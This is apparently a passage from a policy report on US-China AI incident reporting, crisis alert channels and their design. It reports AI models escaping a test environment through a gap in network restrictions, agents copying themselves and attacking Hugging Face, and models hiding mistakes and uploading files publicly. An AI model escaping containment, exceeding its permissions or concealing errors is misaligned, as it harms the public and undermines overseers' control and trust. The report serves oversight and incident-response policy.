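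If the same failure had caused serious damage, the Chinese measures would have given an operator of critical infrastructure one hour to report it. If that hour began when monitoring flagged the breach, the report would have been due while the model was still running. The company could have reported what had happened but not why, and its engineers would have had to write to officials while trying to stop the model.

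A foreign government would therefore have learned about the escape only because OpenAI chose to publish. From the public report, officials in Beijing or Brussels could learn the date, the model's route and the gap in network restrictions that made the escape possible. This was enough for a Chinese laboratory to check whether its own test environments had the same gap. The officials could not demand OpenAI's logs or a list of the other systems it had checked.

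Shorter deadlines would not have changed this, because none of the binding rules clearly covered the event. A better approach would be a voluntary reporting category for any case in which a model gets past a barrier meant to contain it, whether or not it causes harm. American developers may not object much. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the July attack (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) likewise concludes that California needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

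### What aviation did, and what AI lacks

The aviation industry learned from a 1974 crash how valuable reports of near misses can be. That December, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an ambiguous instruction for the approach to the airport. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

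The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines and pilots, responded with a reporting programme. Pilots hesitated to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began to run the system. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, and publish the lessons.

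The protection lets a pilot avoid a fine or suspension only if the violation was unintentional, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found another violation by that pilot in the previous five years. It does not cover crimes or accidents, and separate investigators deal with crashes. According to Wei and Heim, the FAA also maintains at least eight voluntary programmes for groups such as flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

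In aviation, confidential incident reporting has already spread between different political systems. The Civil Aviation University of China has run a reporting system since 2004, and its system belongs to the same international group as NASA's.

AI lacks several of the conditions that make confidential reporting work in aviation:

- A neutral recipient. Like NASA, CAISI cannot punish those who report to it, but its parent department can, through export controls. China's leading evaluators are no more detached from the state.
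- Legal protection. Neither SB 53 nor the EU rules offer a developer immunity for volunteering a near miss. China's measures come closest, because officials may reduce or waive penalties for an operator that took reasonable precautions, reported the incident and limited the damage. But this is at their discretion.
- Anonymity. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands. With perhaps a dozen frontier developers, a report that thousands of agents escaped from a test would identify the company even without its name.
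- Reporters who control their own evidence. A pilot can describe a mistake from memory, while an AI engineer usually needs company logs and may have signed a confidentiality agreement.
- Comparable activity. Airlines fly the same types of aircraft and count their flights. Developers use different test environments and have no agreed measure of how much their models have been running.

The United States and China could each choose a recipient outside its enforcement agencies for voluntary reports of AI incidents, and promise not to use those reports as evidence against the companies that sent them. Each could still punish anything its investigators discovered independently. Anonymity is harder to protect, but the recipients could hold reports for several months and publish lessons drawn from groups of similar cases.

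### Why reports go missing

Developers may be staying silent about incidents because they fear punishment, and recent events give them reason to fear it. After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, it acknowledged dozens of other incidents. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company over a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He sued it in November over the Hugging Face attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026).

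The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, and Hugging Face might have exposed the attack anyway, so the case is not evidence that California punished OpenAI for being open. Even so, a lawyer at another company could reasonably advise against volunteering a similar event that nobody outside had noticed. Immunity for harmful attacks would be too generous, but the state could grant it for reporting near misses and still bring a case like this one.

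A company can delay reporting an incident out of embarrassment even when it has broken no law, because it may lose customers if its safety record looks poor. On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six incidents, the earliest from the previous October, in which models had, among other things, hidden mistakes and uploaded files to public websites. Embarrassment may explain the delay of up to 11 months, but OpenAI may instead have needed time to investigate or may not have recognised the events as important.

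Secrecy laws can block a report that a company is willing to send. China's rules on unpublished software flaws could stop a company from telling foreigners how its model escaped, and an American company that found such a flaw during a classified test would have a similar problem. Both companies could still send a short record saying that a model had escaped through a software flaw and that the company had closed the route, then add the details after the software's maker released a fix.

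Databases built on news stories are a poor substitute for official reports. The OECD's AI incident monitor searches the media automatically, while the AI Incident Database and similar projects rely on submissions from the public. These databases could not have recorded the event of October 2025 until OpenAI disclosed it. They also miss events in countries where reporters cannot safely criticise companies or officials. Most of the AI Incident Database's leading contributors come from civil society rather than industry or government. Eight of the nine industries Wei and Heim studied do not rely on independent databases alone.

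Duplicate reports inflate the count of incidents. New York and Illinois have drawn up frameworks similar to California's, so a single event may eventually produce reports in three states and the EU. It can also be hard to decide how many incidents one report covers. The July attack could count as one incident, because it had one target, or as hundreds, because hundreds of agents took part.

It may also be unclear whether two reports describe the same event. The research firm Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, the same weekend as the DNS escape. Recording this as part of the escape could hide a second failure, but recording it separately might count one failure twice. The best solution is to number reports and events separately, then link them as investigators learn more.

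Editors should link duplicate reports of an incident but keep them all, because a second witness may know something new. In a study of aircraft striking birds and other wildlife, cited by Wei and Heim, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that had first come from other sources.

### More reports do not mean more danger

The number of incident reports in a country depends on the number of events, the share that the rules cover, and the share of those that companies notice and report. Suppose country A has 100 dangerous events in a year. Its rules cover 80% of them, and companies report half of those, so there are 40 reports. Country B has 200 dangerous events, but its rules cover only 10% of them and companies report a fifth of those, so there are 4 reports. Judged by reports alone, country B would seem ten times safer than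 country A, although it had twice as many dangerous events.

The same mistake can make danger seem to rise over time. OpenAI disclosed dozens of incidents in August and September 2026, but all the incidents it had reported before the DNS case dated from 20 July or earlier. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a surge just after the company tightened its controls. Analysts should use the date of the event and mark any change in the rules or in how hard companies were looking.

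Analysts can compare countries more fairly by starting with events that both sets of rules cover, such as deaths, and dividing the number of events by some measure of AI use. They can also use events reported by more than one source to estimate how many nobody reported. Suppose companies report 30 events and outside researchers find 20, with 10 on both lists. The researchers' list contains a third of the companies' events. If it also contains a third of all events, there were about 60 in total. The two lists together contain 40, so both sources missed about 20.

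This estimate assumes that a company's report does not make outsiders more likely to find the same incident. But companies and outsiders both tend to find the most noticeable incidents, so the number missed is probably higher than estimated.

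## Setting up urgent warnings between governments

An urgent warning has to reach someone who can act on it in time, so the sender cannot wait until engineers understand the cause. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings about AI. As of early December, neither government had publicly explained how it would work.

### What the two governments have agreed

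At the New York talks on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc reports that he presented the proposal as a way to communicate rather than a treaty. Chinese officials did not say at the time whether they accepted. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*, the two teams also discussed early warnings of potential threats.

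The agreement followed within a week. Late on Friday 25 September, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese government confirmed it on Saturday in almost the same words, but with a different name for AI. Neither text gave more detail about the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. President Trump's support was also uncertain. According to Roytburg, he had written the day before the announcement that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

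According to The Straits Times, Bessent returned to the subject in a speech on 10 November, describing the channel as a direct line for warnings about serious incidents and saying that the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". "Serious" could cover more than "national security", but he may not have meant to change the threshold. Two days later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* described the channel as still in development.

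The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November added no public detail about the channel. The main AI news Bessent gave afterwards was an understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions, and AsiaOne's account of his remarks does not mention incident alerts. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to draw up an action plan for their wider relationship. That plan could include the channel, but nobody has said it will.

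| | What the governments have said | What they have not said |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To alert each other to AI incidents | Whether this includes attacks by criminals, or dangers that have not yet caused harm |
| Threshold | "National security" in the US proposal; "serious" in Bessent's speech | Who decides that an incident qualifies, and by what test |
| Contacts | Nothing | Which offices send and receive alerts, and whether they work at night |
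| Messages | Nothing | Contents, language and time allowed for a reply |
| Use of information | Nothing | Whether the recipient may pass it on or use it to punish a company |
| Start | Nothing | Whether anyone has tested the channel |

There is no public sign that the channel is operating. It could still be, since two governments could exchange duty officers' telephone numbers without telling the press. They could confirm that it works by announcing a successful test, which would reveal nothing sensitive.

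The channel is separate from a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, which the governments also agreed in September to sign, according to ABC News. If an AI agent damaged a naval supply network, either arrangement could apply. Officials should decide beforehand which one to use, or send the same message through both.

### Calls that nobody answered

Earlier direct lines between China and the United States often failed when officials most needed them. The two countries set up a presidential hotline in 1998. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). When a US Navy surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001 and landed on the island of Hainan,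 American diplomats' calls went unanswered for hours.

The two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. The Chinese ministry refused, and later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

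The problem in 2023 seems to have been how each side views a crisis call, not the equipment. Chinese officials seem to treat a call as a political act that their leaders must approve first, and refusing one as a way to show anger. American officials tend to see it as a practical step that matters most when relations are bad. The two sides also disagree about whom to call. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* notes that the United States has long avoided suggesting that China's defence minister is the right counterpart for its own.

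Some calls did get through. In October 2020, US intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, called General Li Zuocheng to tell him that none was coming. The call may have been easier to accept because neither side had to admit a mistake.

The precedent closest in subject is a cybercrime hotline that Presidents Obama and Xi announced in September 2015. That December, officials were still promising to work out its scope and procedures, and planned a tabletop exercise for the following spring. A gap between an announcement and a working channel is therefore normal. The current gap should cause more concern if the next round of talks also ends without a procedure.

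### Two treaties with fuller procedures

Governments have written more detailed rules for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, but the Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of the 28th, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Five months later, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, provide for similar warnings about outbreaks through the World Health Organization (WHO).

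| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | US-China military telephone links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radiation, actual or likely, that may cross a border and affect another state's safety | Any two of four criteria, such as a serious impact or a risk of international spread; a few diseases always count | Either side's decision to call |
| Contacts | Named offices, available at all times | A national focal point, available at all times | Senior officials, once their staff have arranged a call |
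| Deadline for the first message | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state assesses the event | None |
| Questions from others | The state answers promptly, as far as it reasonably can | The state gives WHO a first reply within 24 hours | No duty to answer |
| Limits on use | None, unless the sender gives the information in confidence | WHO may warn other states in confidence, but go public only in listed circumstances | Whatever the callers agree |

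Both treaties let a government send a warning before it knows the cause, and give the job to a standing office rather than a minister. Neither can force a government to send a warning. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was the source, and no state ever declared an accident.

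### Designing an AI alert

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the AI channel would require the two sides only to accept that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other first. He suggested designated contacts, a system for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. A full design has eight parts, starting with the trigger.

The health regulations offer a good model for the trigger because officials can apply their test quickly. An AI version might ask four questions, and require an alert if the answer to any two is yes:

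1. Could the event kill people or disable an essential service?
2. Has it reached the other country, or could it soon?
3. Has the operator lost control of an AI system?
4. Could the other government mistake it for a deliberate attack?

For OpenAI's September escape, only the third question has a clear yes answer, so the case would not need an alert. For the July attack on Hugging Face, whose site supplies models to developers around the world, the answers to the second and third questions would be yes. These questions are illustrative, and the two sides should try them on past cases before adopting them.

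The focal points, which send and receive alerts, must be staffed around the clock because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington. The Treasury leads the talks, but an office with a permanent watch would be better suited to handling alerts. One such office is the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has exchanged arms-control notices with Moscow since 1988. China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, already deals with foreign counterparts on cyber incidents.

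Neither office could order an AI company to shut down a model, which is the expertise-authority gap that Asia Society describes. Each duty officer therefore needs a list of people with that power whom they can wake. More importantly, each side's leaders should authorise the duty officer in advance to send and acknowledge a first message. If the officer has to wait for political approval, the AI channel will probably fail as the earlier hotlines did.

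Companies also need access to the channel, since a developer or victim will often notice an event before any government does. Manoj Harjani, a Singapore-based researcher, told Lim and Kok that the proposal lacked private-sector involvement. Companies may also control the tools needed for defence. According to Roytburg, Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that his team had tried to use closed American models against the July attack, but was blocked by their safeguards and used an open Chinese model instead.

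Authentication protects the channel from forged alerts, which AI-generated voices have made easier to produce. A written message is safer than a call and gives translators time to work, which is why the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 sent text. It used one-time pads, random keys as long as the messages, which each side delivered through its embassy and used only once. Nobody can break such a cipher mathematically if the keys stay secret, and neither government had to reveal its better encryption methods to the other. The same method would suit short alerts about AI today.

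The first message should be short enough to write in ten minutes. It should include a field for whether the sender's government ordered what is happening, which matters more for AI than for nuclear accidents. Without this information, a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid may assume it is a deliberate attack by the other state.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Real event, message 1 |
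| What is happening | Since 02:10 UTC, an AI agent has been copying itself to rented servers in at least three countries, including yours |
| Intent | Our government did not order this |
| Confidence | High that it is copying itself; low about the cause |
| Suggested action | Block the attached server addresses |
| Next message | 04:10 UTC, even if we know nothing new |

Both sides should agree on the warning form in English and Chinese beforehand, with fixed choices wherever possible. The translator then has only a sentence or two of new text to translate.

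The time allowed for acknowledgement should depend on how fast AI incidents develop. WHO's 24 hours would be far too long for an incident like the September escape, which lasted less than three hours. A duty officer could confirm receipt within 15 minutes and give a first substantive answer within two hours. If no confirmation arrives, the sender should try a backup office and then the embassy. The rules should state that a missing reply is not a sign of hostile intent, because a tired officer or a broken cable could equally explain it.

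Limits on use are harder to enforce. A recipient could promise to use an alert only for defence, not to pass it to other governments without permission, and not to cite it as grounds for sanctions. Cybersecurity teams already mark messages with colours that show how far the recipient may share them. But the sender cannot check what the recipient's intelligence services do with an alert. The better protection is to include only what a defender needs, such as addresses to block, and leave out how the attack works. China would also have to exempt the channel from its rules against sending unpublished software flaws abroad, or its duty officer could break the law by issuing a warning.

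Follow-up begins with the next promised message and ends when both sides agree to close the case. The form must include a way to cancel the warning, because officials hesitate to withdraw an alarm if nobody has told them how. In January 2018 an emergency worker in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the public a missile warning, which the state took 38 minutes to correct. After an AI case closes, a fuller account can go into the routine incident records.

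Drills show whether these arrangements work. Washington and Moscow sent test messages over their hotline every hour, and the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly tests whether national contact points respond. An AI channel could start with one unannounced test a month, at a random hour, and two longer exercises a year that simulate an incident. The most useful measure is the share of tests that the other side acknowledged on time.

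Drills are also the easiest way to keep the channel in use when relations worsen. China suspended several military contacts with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The two governments should therefore agree in writing that the alert channel stays open if other talks stop.

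### How many alerts would be false

Most signs of trouble turn out to be harmless, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a focal point receives 1,000 signals a year, of which 5 are real emergencies. Its first check catches 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 2% of the other 995. That gives 4.5 true alerts (0.90 × 5) and 19.9 false ones (0.02 × 995), so only about 18% of the alerts are true.

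A second check improves this a great deal. Suppose that it passes 90% of the true alerts and 10% of the false ones.

| Illustrative year | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are true | Real emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 4.5 | 19.9 | 18% | 0.5 of 5 |
| Both checks | 4.05 | 1.99 | 67% | 0.95 of 5 |

The other government now receives about 6 alerts a year rather than 24, and two thirds of them are true, so it is much more likely to wake a minister for one. But the share of real emergencies that never produce an alert has risen from 10% to 19%, and every warning arrives later.

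The second check prevents about 17.9 false alerts a year but misses an extra 0.45 real emergencies, a ratio of roughly 40 to 1. Leaving aside the delay, the check is worth having only if missing a real emergency does less harm than 40 false alarms. This could be true of a slow data leak, but is unlikely for an agent spreading through hospital networks, where a false alarm may create only a few hours of work for the recipient.

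The two sides could therefore use both standards. If the danger could spread within hours, a duty officer would send a "provisional" alert after the first check. Otherwise, the officer would wait for the second check. The recipient would know that roughly one provisional alert in five is real, and could respond with measures that take little effort and are easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring.

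The result depends heavily on the assumed share of signals that are real. If that share is only 1 in 1,000, 4% of the alerts that pass the first check are real, as are 29% of those that pass both. The calculation also assumes that the second check can catch the first one's mistakes. Two teams reading the same faulty log would probably make the same error, so the second should use different evidence, such as a call to the company that runs the model. Nobody has published real figures for AI emergencies, and monthly drills would not supply them, so the governments would have to record every signal and how it turned out.

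### Reasons not to warn

A government that has detected a real emergency may still say nothing, most obviously because it fears blame. In November 2021 South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron coronavirus variant, and within days many countries banned travellers from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in detecting variants.

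Chinese officials could expect similar treatment over AI. Lim and Kok report that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the output of American models in "malicious campaigns". China rejected the charge. If one of those companies later lost control of a model, officials in Beijing might expect the US to use their warning as evidence for new export controls. American officials have a similar worry, since a warning about an American model could help China argue that US companies are reckless.

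The channel's rules can reduce this fear by stating that an alert is not an admission of fault. Some fear will remain, because neither government will promise to ignore a disaster. The governments could more realistically make a narrower promise not to penalize each other for sending a warning or for how quickly they sent it.

The possibility of deception also discourages warnings. A government could send a false alert to make its rival disconnect important systems, or to see how the rival responds, so the recipient of an honest alert may suspect a trick and ignore it. Senders can make alerts more believable by including something the recipient can check for itself, such as the address an attack is coming from. They should not ask the recipient to install software, because a supposed repair could contain a backdoor.

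Governments may also benefit from staying silent. An intelligence service that learns of a flaw in widely used software may prefer to exploit it, and would lose that advantage if it warned others. Officials may also hope to fix a problem before anyone notices, as the Soviet government perhaps did after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Silence is less attractive when outsiders can discover events for themselves. WHO may act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. It did so on 1 January 2020, after finding a notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan, and Chinese officials replied two days later.

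A channel between two governments has no equivalent of the WHO to ask such questions, so it needs a second type of message, an enquiry. If American engineers saw an unfamiliar AI agent attacking a port, their government could describe it and ask whether China knew anything about it. If China refused to answer within the agreed time, that would not prove guilt, but Washington would know not to rely on Beijing for help. An enquiry is also easier to send than a confession, so the channel's first real use may be an enquiry.

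### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards for quantum-resistant encryption. Both companies plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

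Some others received a warning before the public did. On 2 December the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their own switch to the new standards, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. US officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It is not publicly known whether anyone in Washington warned Beijing.

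The case meets the first two of the four criteria for an alert, because the weaknesses could eventually threaten essential services and the same algorithms may protect systems in both countries. But it is not an incident in the ordinary sense, because no system had failed and no model had escaped. A channel that covers only incidents could exclude one of the year's most important AI-related dangers, so the rules should also cover discoveries.

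A warning about a discovery can help an attacker even if it contains no technical details. Mathematicians and AI developers have limited time and computing power, and most attempts to break a well-studied algorithm fail, so knowing that an attack exists gives them a much better reason to keep looking. In July 2008, software companies jointly released a fix for a flaw in the internet's naming system. Dan Kaminsky, who had found the flaw, planned to keep its details secret for a month, but other experts worked them out and the method became public after 13 days.

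The new weaknesses might stay secret for longer, since the companies did not even reveal which algorithms to examine. But two companies found them independently, so a third developer with a similar model could probably find them too. This was a strong reason to warn defenders quickly. Replacing cryptography across a bank or a government takes years, and a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once a method becomes available.

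The companies published the remedy without describing the flaw. Anyone, including a Chinese bank, can read the statement and start replacing older encryption. But because the statement was vague, people had to guess what was unsafe. According to the news site Bloomingbit, Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

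A private alert to China could safely have contained little more than the public statement. Naming the algorithms would have told Chinese intelligence which American systems to attack before their owners could replace them. This would have failed the second screening question, since the United States would suffer if China broke a promise to use the information only for defence. The NSA, as an intelligence agency, might also prefer to keep the weaknesses for its own use. A few days' notice of the announcement would still have given Chinese officials time to prepare, and would have been a low-risk first use of the channel.

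Chinese officials will probably want to know whether the weaknesses affect SM2, a Chinese standard for digital signatures and encryption. If American officials gave assurances about the safe algorithms and refused to discuss the others, each refusal would identify a weak one. So they would have to decline every question about a particular algorithm until most users had switched, and tell their Chinese counterparts this in advance.

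## Rules that stay national and limits that need verification

Governments can share alerts and tests and still decide for themselves what to do next. Other governance functions are themselves decisions, such as what a model may say, who may sell it, or who pays when it causes harm, and governments seldom share these with a rival. They also seldom accept a limit on their own AI development unless they can check that the rival is keeping to it too.

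### Six functions that transfer poorly

| Function | Main obstacle | What two rivals could still share |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on speech and political content | Conflicting values | File formats for labelling AI-generated content |
| Licensing | Different views of state power over companies | Test methods that each uses in its own reviews |
| Liability | Distrust of the other side's courts | Facts about how an accident happened |
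| Punishment | Sovereignty | Summaries of closed cases, without names |
| Export controls | Competitive loss | Warnings about criminals who seek dangerous models |
| Open-weight policy | Competitive loss | Research on safeguards that users cannot easily remove |

The values of China and the United States conflict most plainly over speech. Chinese rules require a chatbot to refuse many questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, while an American law requiring the same refusal would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. The Chinese rules are part of a larger system. According to Tech Policy Press, Chinese users face several layers of identity checks and surveillance before they can reach a large online audience, and models already have some political restrictions built into their weights when they are released. A technical standard cannot resolve this conflict because the two countries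 disagree about the rule's purpose.

The United States and China disagree on licensing because they differ over how far the state may control a company. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, credits Chinese regulators with introducing mandatory registration and testing without dramatically slowing innovation. He thinks American officials could learn from how the system works, but warns that many parts of it run counter to American values on free speech and state power. The two countries could share test results more easily than licences, because recognising Chinese licences would let officials in Beijing decide which models Americans may use.

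Liability depends on courts. A Chinese hospital that lost patients because of an American model could sue in China, but might need an American court to make the developer pay. In 2021 a New York judge refused to enforce a Chinese commercial judgment on the grounds that Chinese courts were not independent, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2022. Punishment is even harder because the two countries have no extradition treaty and neither would let the other's regulators fine or jail its engineers.

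Current export controls cannot transfer between the United States and China because each government uses them partly to keep technology from the other. The June order against Anthropic was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips, according to Lawfare. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model and advertised it as available across borders. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries have since proposed controlling exports of 23 AI-related technologies, citing the risk that AI could escape control or spread improperly. Both governments now cite safety as a reason to restrict exports, but that does not make their lists compatible.

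Policy on open-weight models is changing fastest. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier ones for security and keep the most sensitive at home. They attribute China's support for open weights partly to a shortage of computing power and a wish to give domestic chipmakers a model to design for. CNAS (2026), the think tank that published *Red Lines*, notes that the Commerce Ministry discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai how to curb foreign access to the best Chinese models. The options included barring public release.

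Americans disagree about whether to restrict open-weight models. CNAS (2026) argues for restrictions, citing a DeepSeek model that complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and online scams. According to CEPA, US technology companies signed a letter opposing a ban on open weights, and OpenAI joined them days later. Without a settled policy of its own, the US has little to offer China as a common rule. Pressing China could also backfire, since Chinese officials may find it harder to restrict their own models if doing so looks like a concession.

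### Does safety cooperation help censors?

A human-rights advocate could object that joint safety work would make China's information controls look respectable. The Cyberspace Administration censors the internet and also clears AI services for release. If it ran a safety test with CAISI, it could present itself at home and abroad as an ordinary safety regulator that the United States accepts.

The history of China's rules gives this objection some weight. Sheehan writes that the early regulations were meant to stop AI from disrupting existing information controls, and that regulators later used the same tools to label AI content and set rules for companion chatbots. Officials could also adapt safety tools for censorship. For example, a training method that makes a model refuse to explain nerve gas, however cleverly the user asks, could make it refuse just as firmly to discuss detention camps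 in Xinjiang.

The usual reply is to keep cooperation narrow and technical. MacCarthy and Schonander's short list covers cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to infrastructure. Working together on these risks does not require American officials to approve Chinese content rules, and a method for measuring whether a model can design a pathogen is of little use for censorship.

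This reply works better for measurement than for mitigation. MacCarthy and Schonander also want the two sides to exchange alignment and control techniques, and some of these work equally well on any subject. A negotiator who takes the objection seriously could share tests first, and methods for controlling models only after asking what else they could suppress. Publishing the agenda and the results would also make it harder for either government to claim an endorsement the other never gave.

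Choosing the Shanghai AI Laboratory as the partner would reduce the risk of lending legitimacy but not remove it, because only a regulator such as the Cyberspace Administration can act on the laboratory's findings. Any cooperation that achieves something therefore carries some of this risk. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on the danger being addressed, and it is easier to justify for a warning about an AI agent attacking hospitals than for a conference on "responsible" chatbots.

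### How ambitious the talks should be

MacCarthy and Schonander want a regular exchange of practices without bargaining, and without a treaty or even shared norms as its aim. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, support part of this view with the example of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They find that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Even lasting dialogues can be interrupted. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, and they resumed only in 2024.

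The 2026 talks followed this advice by keeping chip controls off the September agenda and planning to compare testing methods, but departed from it by using trade negotiators, whose job is to bargain. MacCarthy and Schonander were too cautious in July when they thought a crisis-management mechanism was more than anyone could reasonably expect from the next phase. By the end of September, the two governments had agreed to open an incident channel.

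Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel" is close to their position but puts more weight on what each country does at home. Its test for sharing a technique is whether the technique adds much more to safety than to capability. By that test, a method that made models 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Sheehan also rejects loosening chip controls in exchange for safety work, because half-hearted work done as a concession would not solve the technical problem.

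Events fit Sheehan's description of the two governments better than the hopes attached to it. Washington created its scheme for testing models before release and Beijing drafted its export controls without any bargain between them. Sheehan also expects dialogue to show each side how well the other understands a risk, but a meeting of trade officials can reveal little about that, and the American threshold for a dangerous model is classified.

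Paul Triolo, an industry analyst whose work the Asia Society paper draws on, thinks the governments could agree on more. MacCarthy and Schonander quote his proposal for a mechanism for them to define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by third parties. The incident channel is a first step toward this mechanism. The Shenzhen understanding touches on autonomous military escalation, but there is no public sign of agreed red lines on the other four subjects.

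McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, takes the most demanding position in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. McGuire thinks lasting safety will require cooperation and probably some constraints on AI development. MacCarthy and Schonander present these constraints as a goal for the dialogue, but McGuire does not expect to obtain them soon and proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four, then negotiating with a Chinese government that fears falling further behind.

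The evidence for McGuire's plan is mixed. McGuire had expected China to use a dialogue to seek access to technology, but China kept chip controls out of the September talks. The United States has applied only part of the proposed pressure. It tightened restrictions on remote access to chips in November but still licenses sales of Nvidia's H200. According to Reuters, Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s while trying to build its own chips. McGuire could still be right if Chinese chips don't improve quickly, but if they do, the controls will lose some of their value as leverage before they produce an agreement.

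Others reject limits altogether. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) begin with AI's potential to amplify a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so much in it. A government that holds back therefore risks a great deal if its rival does not, the same problem that makes a development limit a prisoner's dilemma. Kratsios's objection at the White House concerns who would govern AI, rather than whether a particular limit would be safe. A shared incident form sets no limits and creates no global regulator, so neither objection applies to it.

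Some former officials support US-China dialogue even if it produces no agreement. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, quotes Jeannette Chu, a former US export-control attaché in Beijing, who values dialogue for what it reveals about Chinese AI. Chu added that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese engineers a reason to say less.

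### Two declarations on human control

The two governments have twice reached an understanding about human control of military decisions without creating any means of inspection.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Use of nuclear weapons | Military decisions that use AI |
| Role of humans | "Control" over the decision | "Involved" in it |
| Public record | Written accounts from both governments | Bessent's account of the meeting |
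| Means of checking | None | None |

The Lima statement was relatively easy to make because neither side had to change its plans. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that, according to US National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan, neither country was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. A Biden administration memo had barred using AI to get around existing launch procedures the month before, according to GZERO Media. The statement still added something, because China had resisted a public declaration until Lima. An official Chinese summary repeated the American point about human control, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser.

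MacCarthy and Schonander observe that the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, not whether to follow the policy. Such a declaration can still be useful because it gives officers and diplomats a text to cite when someone proposes the opposite, and a government that abandons it has to explain why. But it provides no warning if a government changes its policy in secret.

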